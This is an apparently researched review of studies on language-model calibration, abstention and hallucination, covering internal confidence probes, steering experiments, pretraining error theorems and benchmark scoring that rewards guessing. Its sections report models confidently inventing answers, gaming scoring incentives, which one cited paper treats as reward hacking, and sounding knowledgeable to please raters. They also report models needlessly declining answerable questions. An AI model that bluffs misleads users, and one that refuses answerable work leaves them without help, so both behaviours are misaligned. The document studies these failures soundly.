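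More recent evidence gives little reason to rely on the wording of an ordinary reply to tell whether a model is unsure. Sadi and colleagues found that hedging phrases are too rare to be much use as a warning. In AbstentionBench, reasoning models expressed uncertainty more often in their chains of thought than in their final answers, which were still definite.

When Kirichenko and colleagues let the judge read the chain of thought along with the answer, precision fell, so the chain of thought does not seem to be a better guide. Precision fell especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise itself at length. Such a model expresses doubt even about good answers, so its doubt is weaker evidence about any particular one.

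Numerical confidence is easier to check. At least one prominent test, a set of very hard academic questions called Humanity's Last Exam, has an official prompt that asks for a confidence score with every answer. Artificial Analysis uses that prompt for a revised set of 1,000 questions but reports the results as accuracy scores. It could also use the same replies to calculate how often a model is right when it states 90% confidence, which matters more than accuracy to someone deciding whether to trust a single answer.

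Confidence is harder to get right when a model works as an agent on a task with many steps. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 97% of the time, independently and with no chance to repair a mistake, it completes the task correctly only 54% of the time. If it were as confident in the result as in a typical step, it would be badly overconfident.

Agents also have fewer ways to express doubt than chatbots. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work by Artificial Analysis, an agent can take up to 500 turns to produce documents or spreadsheets, but can't ask the user anything. It may give up if essential files are missing or the request makes no sense, but it is told not to give up just because the task is hard. If it finishes a spreadsheet that has a 40% chance of being right, it is supposed to submit it, and can mention the doubt in the files or in the brief summary submitted with them.

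## Whether a model carries a signal of its own ignorance

A model that rarely expresses doubt may still carry information about how likely it is to be right. The argument that models know more about their limits than they say makes four claims:

- A model's internal activity separates questions it can answer from questions it can't.
- This signal tracks what the model knows, and not merely whether a name is familiar.
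- The signal influences whether the model answers or abstains.
- The signal is strong enough to prevent unsupported answers.

Many leading models guess on most of the questions they can't answer, so at least one of these claims must be false for them.

Internal activity here means the numbers a model computes on the way to its next token. The model keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates the numbers in a series of layers. After the last layer, it turns the final list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. Researchers usually read information from the lists at earlier layers by training a probe, a simple classifier, on labelled examples such as questions the model got right and questions it got wrong.

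### Reading confidence from inside a model

Early results were discouraging. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) found that the probabilities T5, BART and GPT-2 assigned to their answers did not match how often those answers were right.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, got much better results at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration fell sharply, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Comparing the given options is evidently easier for a model than recognising that none of them is right.

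They then trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. A model answered each trivia question 30 times, with some randomness, and the share of correct answers became the target. The researchers added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict that share. On new trivia questions, the prediction had an AUROC of 0.864. They also tried it on other kinds of task, with these results:

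| Task | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on every task except maths word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |

A predictor trained only on trivia works well for arithmetic but is not much better than chance at story completion, where it gives almost everything a low score. Training on more kinds of task helps a lot, even with maths word problems, which neither version had seen. But such a predictor may still not work on a new kind of question.

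There are also two reasons to doubt that the predictor detects self-knowledge the model already had. First, it learns from labels, so it may learn which questions are hard for any model rather than which ones this model can answer. Kadavath and colleagues checked this with two models of similar ability that had learned from different text. Predictors did somewhat better on their own model than on the other one, so they had learned more than general difficulty, but the effect was small. Second, the researchers adjusted all of the model's weights during this training, not just the extra output, so they may have taught the model some of the ability.

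Later methods leave the model unchanged and train only a separate classifier. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The classifiers had to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, such as a question about a passage that doesn't contain the answer. A detector called HaMI, which reads the internal activity at selected tokens, had an average AUROC of 0.84. Even a classifier that read a few dozen randomly chosen parts of each model averaged 0.76, so information about answerability seems to be spread widely through a model. Transfer to new datasets was better than in 2022, though still imperfect. HaMI made the right decision on 79% of questions from the datasets it had trained on and 74% of questions from a new set about matters with no definitive answer.

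Those labels describe the question, not what the model knows. The signal is often weaker when the question is fine but the model may be wrong. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a single internal feature in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), a probe for right and wrong answers to difficult factual questions reached an AUROC of only 0.59 in Gemma 3 27B. The first claim is therefore true, but the signal ranges from excellent to barely useful at separating the questions, depending on the task and on whether the classifier was trained on similar questions.

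### Knowledge and familiar names

A model often encounters a name many times in training without learning much about the person. A signal that responds only to the name would then be wrong in the cases where a guess sounds most plausible.

Ferrando and colleagues studied this signal in two Gemma 2 models and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

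To find where the models distinguish known entities from unknown ones, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features chosen from many thousands. Each feature is a direction in that activity, and people can often say what it responds to. For each feature, the researchers subtracted the share of unknown entities on which it was active from the share of known ones. They looked for features with a large difference, positive or negative, for all four kinds of entity.

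The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, one is active on "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The researchers also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity features were active more often on these titles, and the known-entity features less often.

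The researchers next added these features to the model's activity while it ran, a technique called steering. They used 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which the model already declined to answer. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the smaller model decline almost all of them. Preventing the model from adding that feature to its own activity greatly reduced how often it declined. Without steering, the model declined to answer a question about an invented player called Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when the researchers strengthened the known-entity feature.

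The researchers found these features in the base model, before post-training, yet the same features control when the assistant declines to answer. So post-training seems to have connected saying "I don't know" to a signal that the model had already developed in pretraining.

The features also affect recall. Attention heads move information between tokens, and some of them retrieve facts from the last token of a name. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduces that attention even when the name is known, so the model is less likely to recall facts it has learned.

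The steering was about twice the size of the activity it was added to, so the results are better evidence of what the features can do than of how much they normally do. The effects were also smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The signal had little influence on what the smaller Gemma model said about its own knowledge. When asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and steering changed this only slightly.

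Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku that distinguish familiar entities from unfamiliar ones and determine whether the model answers a factual question or says it doesn't know. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* adds that the model declines unfamiliar questions by default, and that "known entity" circuits override this default, sometimes wrongly.

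This arrangement could fail when a model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact it is asked for. Suppose a model has seen an actor's name in thousands of cast lists but has never seen his date of birth. The familiar name triggers the "known" signal, which switches off the default "I don't know", and the model makes up a plausible date. If the actor were obscure, the default would stay on and the model would say it doesn't know.

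The Gemma experiment doesn't settle how often this happens. Ferrando and colleagues discarded entities about which the model got only one fact right, which would be some of the best cases for separating familiarity from knowledge.

Other results suggest that some signals respond to more than a name. Kadavath and colleagues found that their predictor's score rose when the prompt included a document that addressed the question, even though the name in the question was no more familiar. Ferrando and colleagues read the Gemma 2B feature that separates right answers from wrong ones after the model had processed the whole question. That feature is most active on text about undisclosed facts, such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation", but its AUROC of 0.73 is far from reliable. So the second claim is partly true. Models carry signals about particular facts as well as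 names, but the mechanism researchers understand best depends on names.

### Whether the signal affects the decision

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Kumaran and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested whether confidence influences the decision to abstain. They took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and had another model write three wrong options for each. For a question about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the options were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate, which is not a plausible answer.

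The main results cover GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions when it had the option. The exclusion is understandable, since 40 abstentions are too few to fit a statistical model well. But it limits the study to models that already abstained more often, and omits the one whose confidence seems to have had the least effect on whether it abstained.

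In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to its choice and used a separate 1,000 questions to rescale it to match the model's accuracy. They also showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence by picking one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They took both measures before the models could abstain.

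In the second phase, the researchers added a fifth option for abstaining. They warned in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question had a correct answer. GPT-4o got 30.0% of the questions right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. The lower its confidence had been in the first phase, the more likely it was to abstain. Confidence had an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its topic, its wording, or how easily a search of Wikipedia turned up related text.

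From these choices, they estimated each model's implicit threshold, the confidence at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

| Model | Correct when forced to answer | AUROC of rescaled confidence | Abstained when allowed to | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 0.75 | 57% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 0.68 | 82% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 66% | 0.70 | 44% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 0.63 | 27% | 38% |

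The threshold for GPT-4o is uncertain, since it depends on the fit. The simplest version, with confidence as the only predictor, puts it at about 56%. All four models also switched gradually from abstaining to answering, so a threshold only roughly describes their behavior.

In the third phase, the researchers intervened in Gemma, the only one of the four models whose internal activity they examined. They averaged its activity over 25 questions where it strongly preferred answering to abstaining, and over 25 where that preference was weak, then took the difference between the two averages. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference didn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then added or subtracted this difference while Gemma handled 500 other questions. Gemma normally abstained on about 28% of them. Steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%,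 and steering towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%. The changes were at most 6% of the size of Gemma's activity in the layer concerned, which makes this result more convincing than the one from the very strong steering of Gemma 2.

The result is still slightly circular because the researchers chose the two groups of questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of the abstention option. The direction they found therefore contains some of the tendency to abstain as well as confidence in an answer. The same problem affects their estimate that 67% of the effect came from shifting confidence and 26% from a change in the decision rule, because their measure of shifting confidence includes the probability of abstaining.

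In the fourth phase, the prompt included a confidence threshold that varied from 0% to 100%. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, and their confidence from the first phase still helped to predict which questions they declined. But they didn't apply the threshold accurately. When GPT-4o's rescaled confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but at a threshold of about 46% it was as likely to abstain as to answer.

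Gemma hardly responded to the original wording, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Moon's small open models also barely responded to stated thresholds, so a model may be able to link its confidence to a stated threshold but do so only with the right prompt.

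The third claim therefore has good support for these models in this setting. But a signal can affect a model's decision to abstain without being accurate. When GPT-4o was allowed to abstain, its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. If abstaining changed none of its other answers, it would have correctly answered about 340 of the 566 questions it declined. Under the scoring rule given earlier, abstaining this way scores higher than answering every question only if the penalty for an error is more than about 1.5 times the reward for a correct answer.

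The models' own descriptions of their confidence were even less accurate, with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.60. Yet adding these descriptions to token probabilities improved predictions of abstention in all four models. The decision to abstain therefore seems to depend partly on a signal that barely predicts whether the answer is right. Gemma's internal activity also predicted its later abstentions much better than the two confidence measures combined, and Kumaran and colleagues don't know what the extra information is.

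The multiple-choice format limits how far these results extend. Gemma's internal activity contained no readable trace of either confidence measure at the end of the question, and its confidence appeared only after it had seen the options. Someone who asks a chatbot an ordinary question provides no options, so any useful signal has to come from the question or from an answer the model is forming. The models also had to reply with a single number without reasoning first, whereas many current models reason at length before they answer.

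### Whether the signal is strong enough

Nguyen and colleagues studied free-form answers and tried to explain why models answer unanswerable questions although their internal activity marks many of those questions as unanswerable. They tested ten models from five families on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. Half the questions were answerable. The unanswerable questions in the first dataset are about things nobody knows, such as future events. In the second, they come with passages that don't contain the answer. In the third, they require several documents, one of which is missing.

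They measured each model's preference just before its first token. They collected 17 words that models use to begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Insufficient" and "I" (as in "I don't know"), and treated every other token as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin for a question x is

margin(x) = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin correctly predicted whether the model answered.

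The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. That share ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

Each layer of a model adds to the running list of numbers, so the final margin is approximately a sum of contributions from individual components. To find out which components produce the margin, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each of about 80 promising ones per model and tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the tuning twice, once with a pressure to close every gate and once with a pressure to open every gate. They called a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to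 open. They ignored the rest, whose gates followed the pressure.

The components that resisted make up the "Commit-Abstain Circuit", typically about 5% of a model's components. By 70% of the way through the layers, components promoting an answer outnumbered those promoting abstention by about 2.5 to 1 on average. The margin moved towards answering until about 80% of the way through, even on unanswerable questions that the model finally declined. The abstention signals pulled it back only after that, and often not far enough.

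Amplifying the components partly supports this account. When the researchers made the abstention-promoting components up to three times as strong, unsupported answers fell from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions, but false abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5% of answerable questions. Even amplifying these components a thousandfold didn't eliminate unsupported answers, whereas amplifying the commitment-promoting components tenfold removed most false abstentions.

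Removing the commitment-promoting components switched 31.7% of all decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, although it should have made models answer less often. The mismatch comes partly from how the components are named. The names reflect whether a component pushes the margin up more on answerable or on unanswerable questions, so an "abstention-promoting" component can push towards answering on both. The circuit clearly affects the decision, but it is not a simple contest between one group of components that favours answering and a later, weaker group that favours abstaining.

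The models declined answerable questions about as often as they answered unanswerable ones, so weak abstention alone doesn't explain their mistakes either. Qwen 3.5 9B gave the fewest unsupported answers but declined 45% of the answerable questions. Llama 3.1 8B is an extreme case. On the questions with a missing document, its margin was a strong signal, with an AUROC of 0.875, and it answered only 1.6% of the unanswerable questions. But its threshold was in the wrong place, so it also declined 74% of the answerable ones.

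Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the contributions of the circuit's components. On held-out questions, it chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points more than the model's own margin. They report that false abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Half the questions were answerable, so if those rates are shares of the answerable questions, unsupported answers fell from about 29.6% to 24.5% of the unanswerable ones.

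| | Model's own margin | Small classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 69.2% | 81.4% |
| Answerable questions declined | 32.0% | 12.7% |
| Unanswerable questions answered | 29.6% | about 24.5% (calculated) |

Most of the gain came from answering questions that the models had wrongly declined. Unsupported answers fell by only about five points. A stricter threshold would prevent more unsupported answers but bring back some of the false abstentions. So even a classifier trained for this purpose, with direct access to the relevant components, doesn't extract a signal strong enough to prevent unsupported answers without losing many good ones.

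The comparison also somewhat favours the classifier, because the researchers tuned its threshold on labelled examples but fixed the margin's threshold at zero. Moving the margin's threshold would probably have helped models such as Llama 3.1 8B a good deal, without any knowledge of the circuit. The classifier does add something beyond a better threshold, since its AUROC was 0.864, compared with 0.782 for the margin on the same questions. On two datasets it hadn't trained on, the average gain in correct decisions was 6.9 points.

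These results show little about ordinary gaps in a model's knowledge, because Nguyen and colleagues excluded wrong answers to answerable questions. Some of the "false" abstentions may have been correct, since the researchers labelled a question answerable if an answer existed, even if the model had not learned it.

The models are small, too. The researchers found similar circuits in two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, and the classifier improved their decisions on new datasets by an average of 6.3 points. This is some evidence that the pattern isn't limited to small models, but the two larger ones are still well behind the current leaders.

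The available evidence on the leading models is mostly about their behaviour. Gemini 4 Argon's very low hallucination rate could mean that the fourth claim is close to true of it, or only that it combines a mediocre signal with a very cautious threshold for answering. GPT-4o showed that combination on a smaller scale when it declined hundreds of questions it could have answered.

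## Why models guess when they could decline

In about a year, Google's models went from guessing on most of the questions they couldn't answer to guessing on very few. A weak internal signal can explain why a model misjudges some questions, but not a change this large and fast, which points to training. Kalai and colleagues give the best-known account of how training leads models to guess in their 2026 *Nature* paper. They argue that pretraining makes a model invent plausible answers when it doesn't know the real ones, and that the tests developers use to compare models then favour those that keep guessing.

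### Errors that come from pretraining

The first half of the argument is a theorem about models trained on error-free text. It connects producing true statements with a task that looks easier, judging whether a given statement is valid.

Take all the plausible texts a model could produce and split them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Then make a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can act as the judge. It computes a probability for each text, and the text counts as valid if that probability is above a cut-off of 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

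error rate of the model's own output ≥ 2 × misclassification rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ

The last two terms are usually small. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. The term δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of real text that falls above the cut-off and the share of the model's output that does.

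The proof handles the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. If the judge accepts a false text, the model has given that text a probability above 1/|E|, while the text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to its misclassification rate. If the judge rejects valid texts that make up 10% of real text, they make up 5% of the test. When δ is near zero, the model also puts about 10% of its probability below the cut-off. There are few valid texts, and each gets at most 1/|E| there, so nearly all of that 10% goes to errors, which is again about twice the 5% misclassified.

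Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave too much total probability to the texts above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, and training adjusts the model to make such improvements.

The theorem implies that a pretrained model will make errors wherever it can't tell valid statements from false ones. Models seldom misspell words because spelling follows patterns. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a second theorem uses the singleton rate to estimate how often a model will be wrong. This rate is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples.

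The idea behind it goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the first 100 birds that a birdwatcher sees are the only ones of their species so far, there is a chance of about 20% that the next bird belongs to a new species. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in training concern people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of further statements of the same kind will concern people whose birthday never appeared. Nothing in training favours the right date for those people over the other 364, so nearly every date the model gives them will be wrong. With a probability of at least 99%,

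error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With a singleton rate of 20%, perfect calibration and 100 million examples, the bound is 18%. With a million examples it is 8%, so the headline figure of "at least about 20%" depends on having a lot of data. The bound can't be much higher, because a simple calibrated learner described by Kalai and colleagues errs on about 20%. It memorises every answer it sees and picks at random for the rest.

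Including many examples of "I don't know" in the training text doesn't solve the problem of guessing, and the theorem allows for such examples. A calibrated model answers a question with "I don't know" about as often as that answer follows the question in the text. But people write "I don't know" when they don't know something themselves, which has little to do with what the model has learned.

The second theorem makes strong assumptions:

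- Every statement in the training text is valid.
- Questions come from the same distribution in training and in use.
- Each question has one right answer, which can be written in only one way.
- Chance picks that answer independently of all the others, so no pattern helps.

Kalai and colleagues expect models trained on real text, which contains errors, to hallucinate more than the bound's minimum. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, allowed that the messiness of the real world might instead reduce the minimum.

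Singletons also don't explain every kind of invention. Models often make up references to books and articles, although most publications appear many times in training text, on authors' web pages and in other papers' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause here is the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. A model that predicts each word from only the previous two is an extreme example of a poor model. After "completely out of", it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, however much text it is trained on.

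Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how hallucination relates to the share of facts that appear only once in training, using models small enough to control fully. They trained very simple word predictors on 10,000 film records each and varied how many records appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, hallucination rose from about 0% to about 50%. The smaller rise in hallucination is compatible with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration from the share of records that appear once, because miscalibration rose too.

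They then deliberately miscalibrated the models by retraining them on a small part of the data, which raised the probability they gave to the facts in it. In these models and in larger ones fine-tuned on short biographies, repeating as little as 5% of the examples cut hallucination by up to 40% with no loss of accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for its journal, so it isn't a fully independent check on their theory.

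Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that even if miscalibration reduces hallucination, giving up calibration offers a model only a limited way to avoid hallucinating altogether. Hallucination depends on how often a model produces statements that weren't in its training data, and a model that produces them will, with high probability, hallucinate. In this framework, the safe course is to repeat what the training data contained.

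### Two meanings of calibration

These theorems seem to imply that a calibrated model has to make things up, but, as described earlier, an assistant needs calibration to decline well. The two claims appear to conflict because "calibration" refers to a different property in each.

In the theorems, a model is calibrated if it produces kinds of text about as often as they occur in its training data. This differs from the earlier definition, which describes how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

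Suppose a model has never encountered a particular person's birthday, and text about birthdays nearly always gives a date. A model with calibrated output gives a date chosen roughly at random, and is wrong 364 times out of 365. An assistant can instead say that it doesn't know and that any particular date has a 1 in 365 chance. Its confidence is then perfectly calibrated and it has asserted nothing false, but its output is badly calibrated, because it says "I don't know" where ordinary text would give a date. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and write that a well-trained assistant's output should be poorly calibrated.

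Calibrated confidence doesn't prevent hallucination. A model that always answered wrongly and reported 0% confidence each time would have no calibration error. If its answers were always right but it still reported 0%, it would have the highest possible calibration error without ever hallucinating.

The two meanings coincide on multiple-choice questions, where the model's probability of printing "B" can also serve as its confidence that B is right. Kalai and colleagues use a chart from OpenAI to show that GPT-4's probabilities on such questions were well calibrated after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning. The loss of calibration has no benefit here, since the model still picks a letter every time and its probabilities are less informative.

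Hallucination is therefore inevitable only for a model that keeps imitating text. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that never hallucinates would be easy to build from a table of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else. Post-training can move a model in that direction, and the second half of their argument is about why it hasn't moved models further.

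### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. This is the earlier scoring rule with an error penalty of 0, so any answer with even a small chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Access to a search engine doesn't change this, because a model can still expect to score higher by guessing whenever the search fails.

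This can mislead someone choosing between two models. For example, Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini is the better model by accuracy alone, but it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. The last row shows that GPT-5-mini can answer at least as many questions correctly when told to guess. It also shows that the questions GPT-5-mini had declined were mostly ones it would have got wrong. When told to guess, it answered about another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points, so it was right on roughly one in eleven of those it had declined.

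Kalai and colleagues examined how ten benchmarks from influential mid-2025 leaderboards score "I don't know". The benchmarks cover science, mathematics, programming, logic and following instructions. Nine give that answer no credit. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, so "I don't know" would probably score below a reply with made-up details. Several of the ten also use language models as graders, which sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct.

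The sample of ten benchmarks is small but well chosen, since Google and OpenAI reported results on many of them when they released models. Some less prominent tests do reward abstention. One test of social bias describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of a bombing. The correct answer to the question of who planted the bomb is that nobody can tell.

The survey shows what the tests reward, but not that this reward makes models guess. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimise for test scores when they choose data, model designs and training methods. That is plausible, but they offer no experiment on it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects that they name two causes of hallucination, the model's inability to recall a fact and its incentive to answer anyway, without separating them empirically. It proposes separating them by comparing questions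 about obscure but real works with questions that have no answer. The model can recall almost nothing in either case, but the honest reply differs.

Scoring also affects behaviour more directly, through the reinforcement learning that developers use for reasoning models. Software typically gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the training has the same flaw as the benchmarks. Kirichenko and colleagues' results for the Tülu 3 models fit this account, since abstention fell after the stage that used such rewards. Developers set these rewards and can change them without waiting for a leaderboard to be redesigned. Three of the *Nature* paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, so its emphasis on public benchmarks may understate how much developers could do alone.

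### Stating the price of an error

The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, which is Chow's rule applied to a test. Kalai and colleagues also want tests to state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. They want the main benchmarks to adopt it because, they argue, a separate hallucination test has little influence when hundreds of others reward guessing.

If a test doesn't state its penalty for wrong answers, a model can lose points merely because it is more or less cautious than the examiner. If the test states the penalty, a single model can do well at every penalty level by guessing when errors lose no points and abstaining when they lose many.

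In February 2026 the researchers tested whether open rubrics would favour a simple method of reducing hallucination. The model answers a question twice, then checks whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one. Otherwise it abstains. The researchers ran four leading models on all the SimpleQA questions, with and without this check.

| Model | Accuracy, no rubric stated | Accuracy, rubric stated | Score at penalty 1, rubric stated |
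|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

In each cell, the first figure is without the check and the second is with it. The check greatly reduces errors, but it also lowers all four models' ordinary accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to about 9%, while its right answers fell by ten percentage points. That exchange is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one.

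Part of the improvement under open rubrics comes from a change in the method. In the middle column, where errors aren't penalized, the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains. The check also helps when the penalty is hidden. With no rubric in the prompt, a penalty of 1 applied afterwards gives Gemini 3 Pro 0.43 without the check and 0.52 with it. So the check is useful because errors are penalized, and stating the penalty mainly prevents a cautious model from losing points by abstaining when they aren't. Claude Opus 4.5 benefited most from this. It declined about a third of the questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring, and its accuracy rose by nine points when it was instructed to guess.

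The models did much worse at higher stakes. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them. A score below zero at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although its instructions were to answer only if it was more than 75% likely to be right. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, though not nearly enough.

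### Whether better scoring would be enough

People who ask a chatbot a question almost never say how bad a wrong answer would be, so Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated penalty are more realistic. A model could do perfectly under open rubrics and still guess by default, as Gemini 3 Pro did on about 99% of the questions when its prompt gave no rubric. Someone still has to decide how cautious a model should be without a rubric. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests with hidden but sensible penalties could measure how well a model judges the seriousness of an error for itself, though they expect agreeing on the penalties to be hard.

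Besides accuracy tests, training on people's choices between pairs of replies also gives models an incentive to guess. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a confident reply that is slightly wrong to an accurate one that hedges, so models learn to sound knowledgeable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that reward models trained on these choices inherit the preference. This is plausible, because a rater who can't check a date can still see that only one reply gives a date. If so, changing how leaderboards score answers would leave a large part of the incentive in place.

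The evidence on preference training is mixed. Moon compared versions of four small open models from before and after preference training. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. Rescaling the confidence with a single number removed most of the difference, and confidence still ranked right answers above wrong ones almost as well as before, so the training had inflated the models' confidence without making it uninformative. All four models also scored better after preference training under a rule that penalised errors. Preference training also helped Tülu 3 with most kinds of question that call for abstention. Raters' preference for confident answers probably contributes to guessing, but these results don't support the view that it is the main reason models guess.

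Stating a penalty for wrong answers may also have little effect on a model's behaviour. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models school maths problems, medical exam questions and graduate science questions, with stated penalties from 1 to 100. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, answering makes sense only when the model is more than 99% sure.

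It isn't clear why these models ignored the penalty when the four in the *Nature* experiment responded to it. Kalai and colleagues told models the confidence below which they should abstain, whereas Mohamadi and colleagues told them the penalty and asked for the highest expected score. This difference in wording may not explain the results, because Kalai and colleagues also tried stating penalties on a small scale and got similar results. The type of question may matter more. After working through a maths problem, a model has a complete argument for its answer, right or wrong, which it doesn't have when asked for an obscure date.

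To find where small models fail, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, gave the scoring rule, and asked whether to submit the answer or abstain, so the model didn't have to estimate its own reliability. The 12 versions averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Two other open models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when the prompt named abstention as an option without giving the probability, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased these two models' abstention on their own answers by only about three percentage points.

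A model can also fail because it poorly estimates its chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a scoring rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that this estimate is accurate.

These results are evidence against the idea that a line in the prompt is enough. They are weaker evidence against the proposal itself, because nobody had trained or selected these models to do well under stated penalties. Kalai and colleagues claim that new scoring would give developers a reason to reduce guessing, and testing that would require changing the scoring over several generations of models.

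Some critics reject the explanation. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that hallucination comes from the architecture of language models and will persist whatever incentives developers set. This seems to overlook half of the explanation, since the pretraining theorems describe a statistical cause unrelated to benchmarks. The critics are right that a lookup table with a calculator proves little about systems that write freely on any subject. But architecture alone does not easily explain why leading language models from different companies range from 4% to 59% on the same test of guessing.

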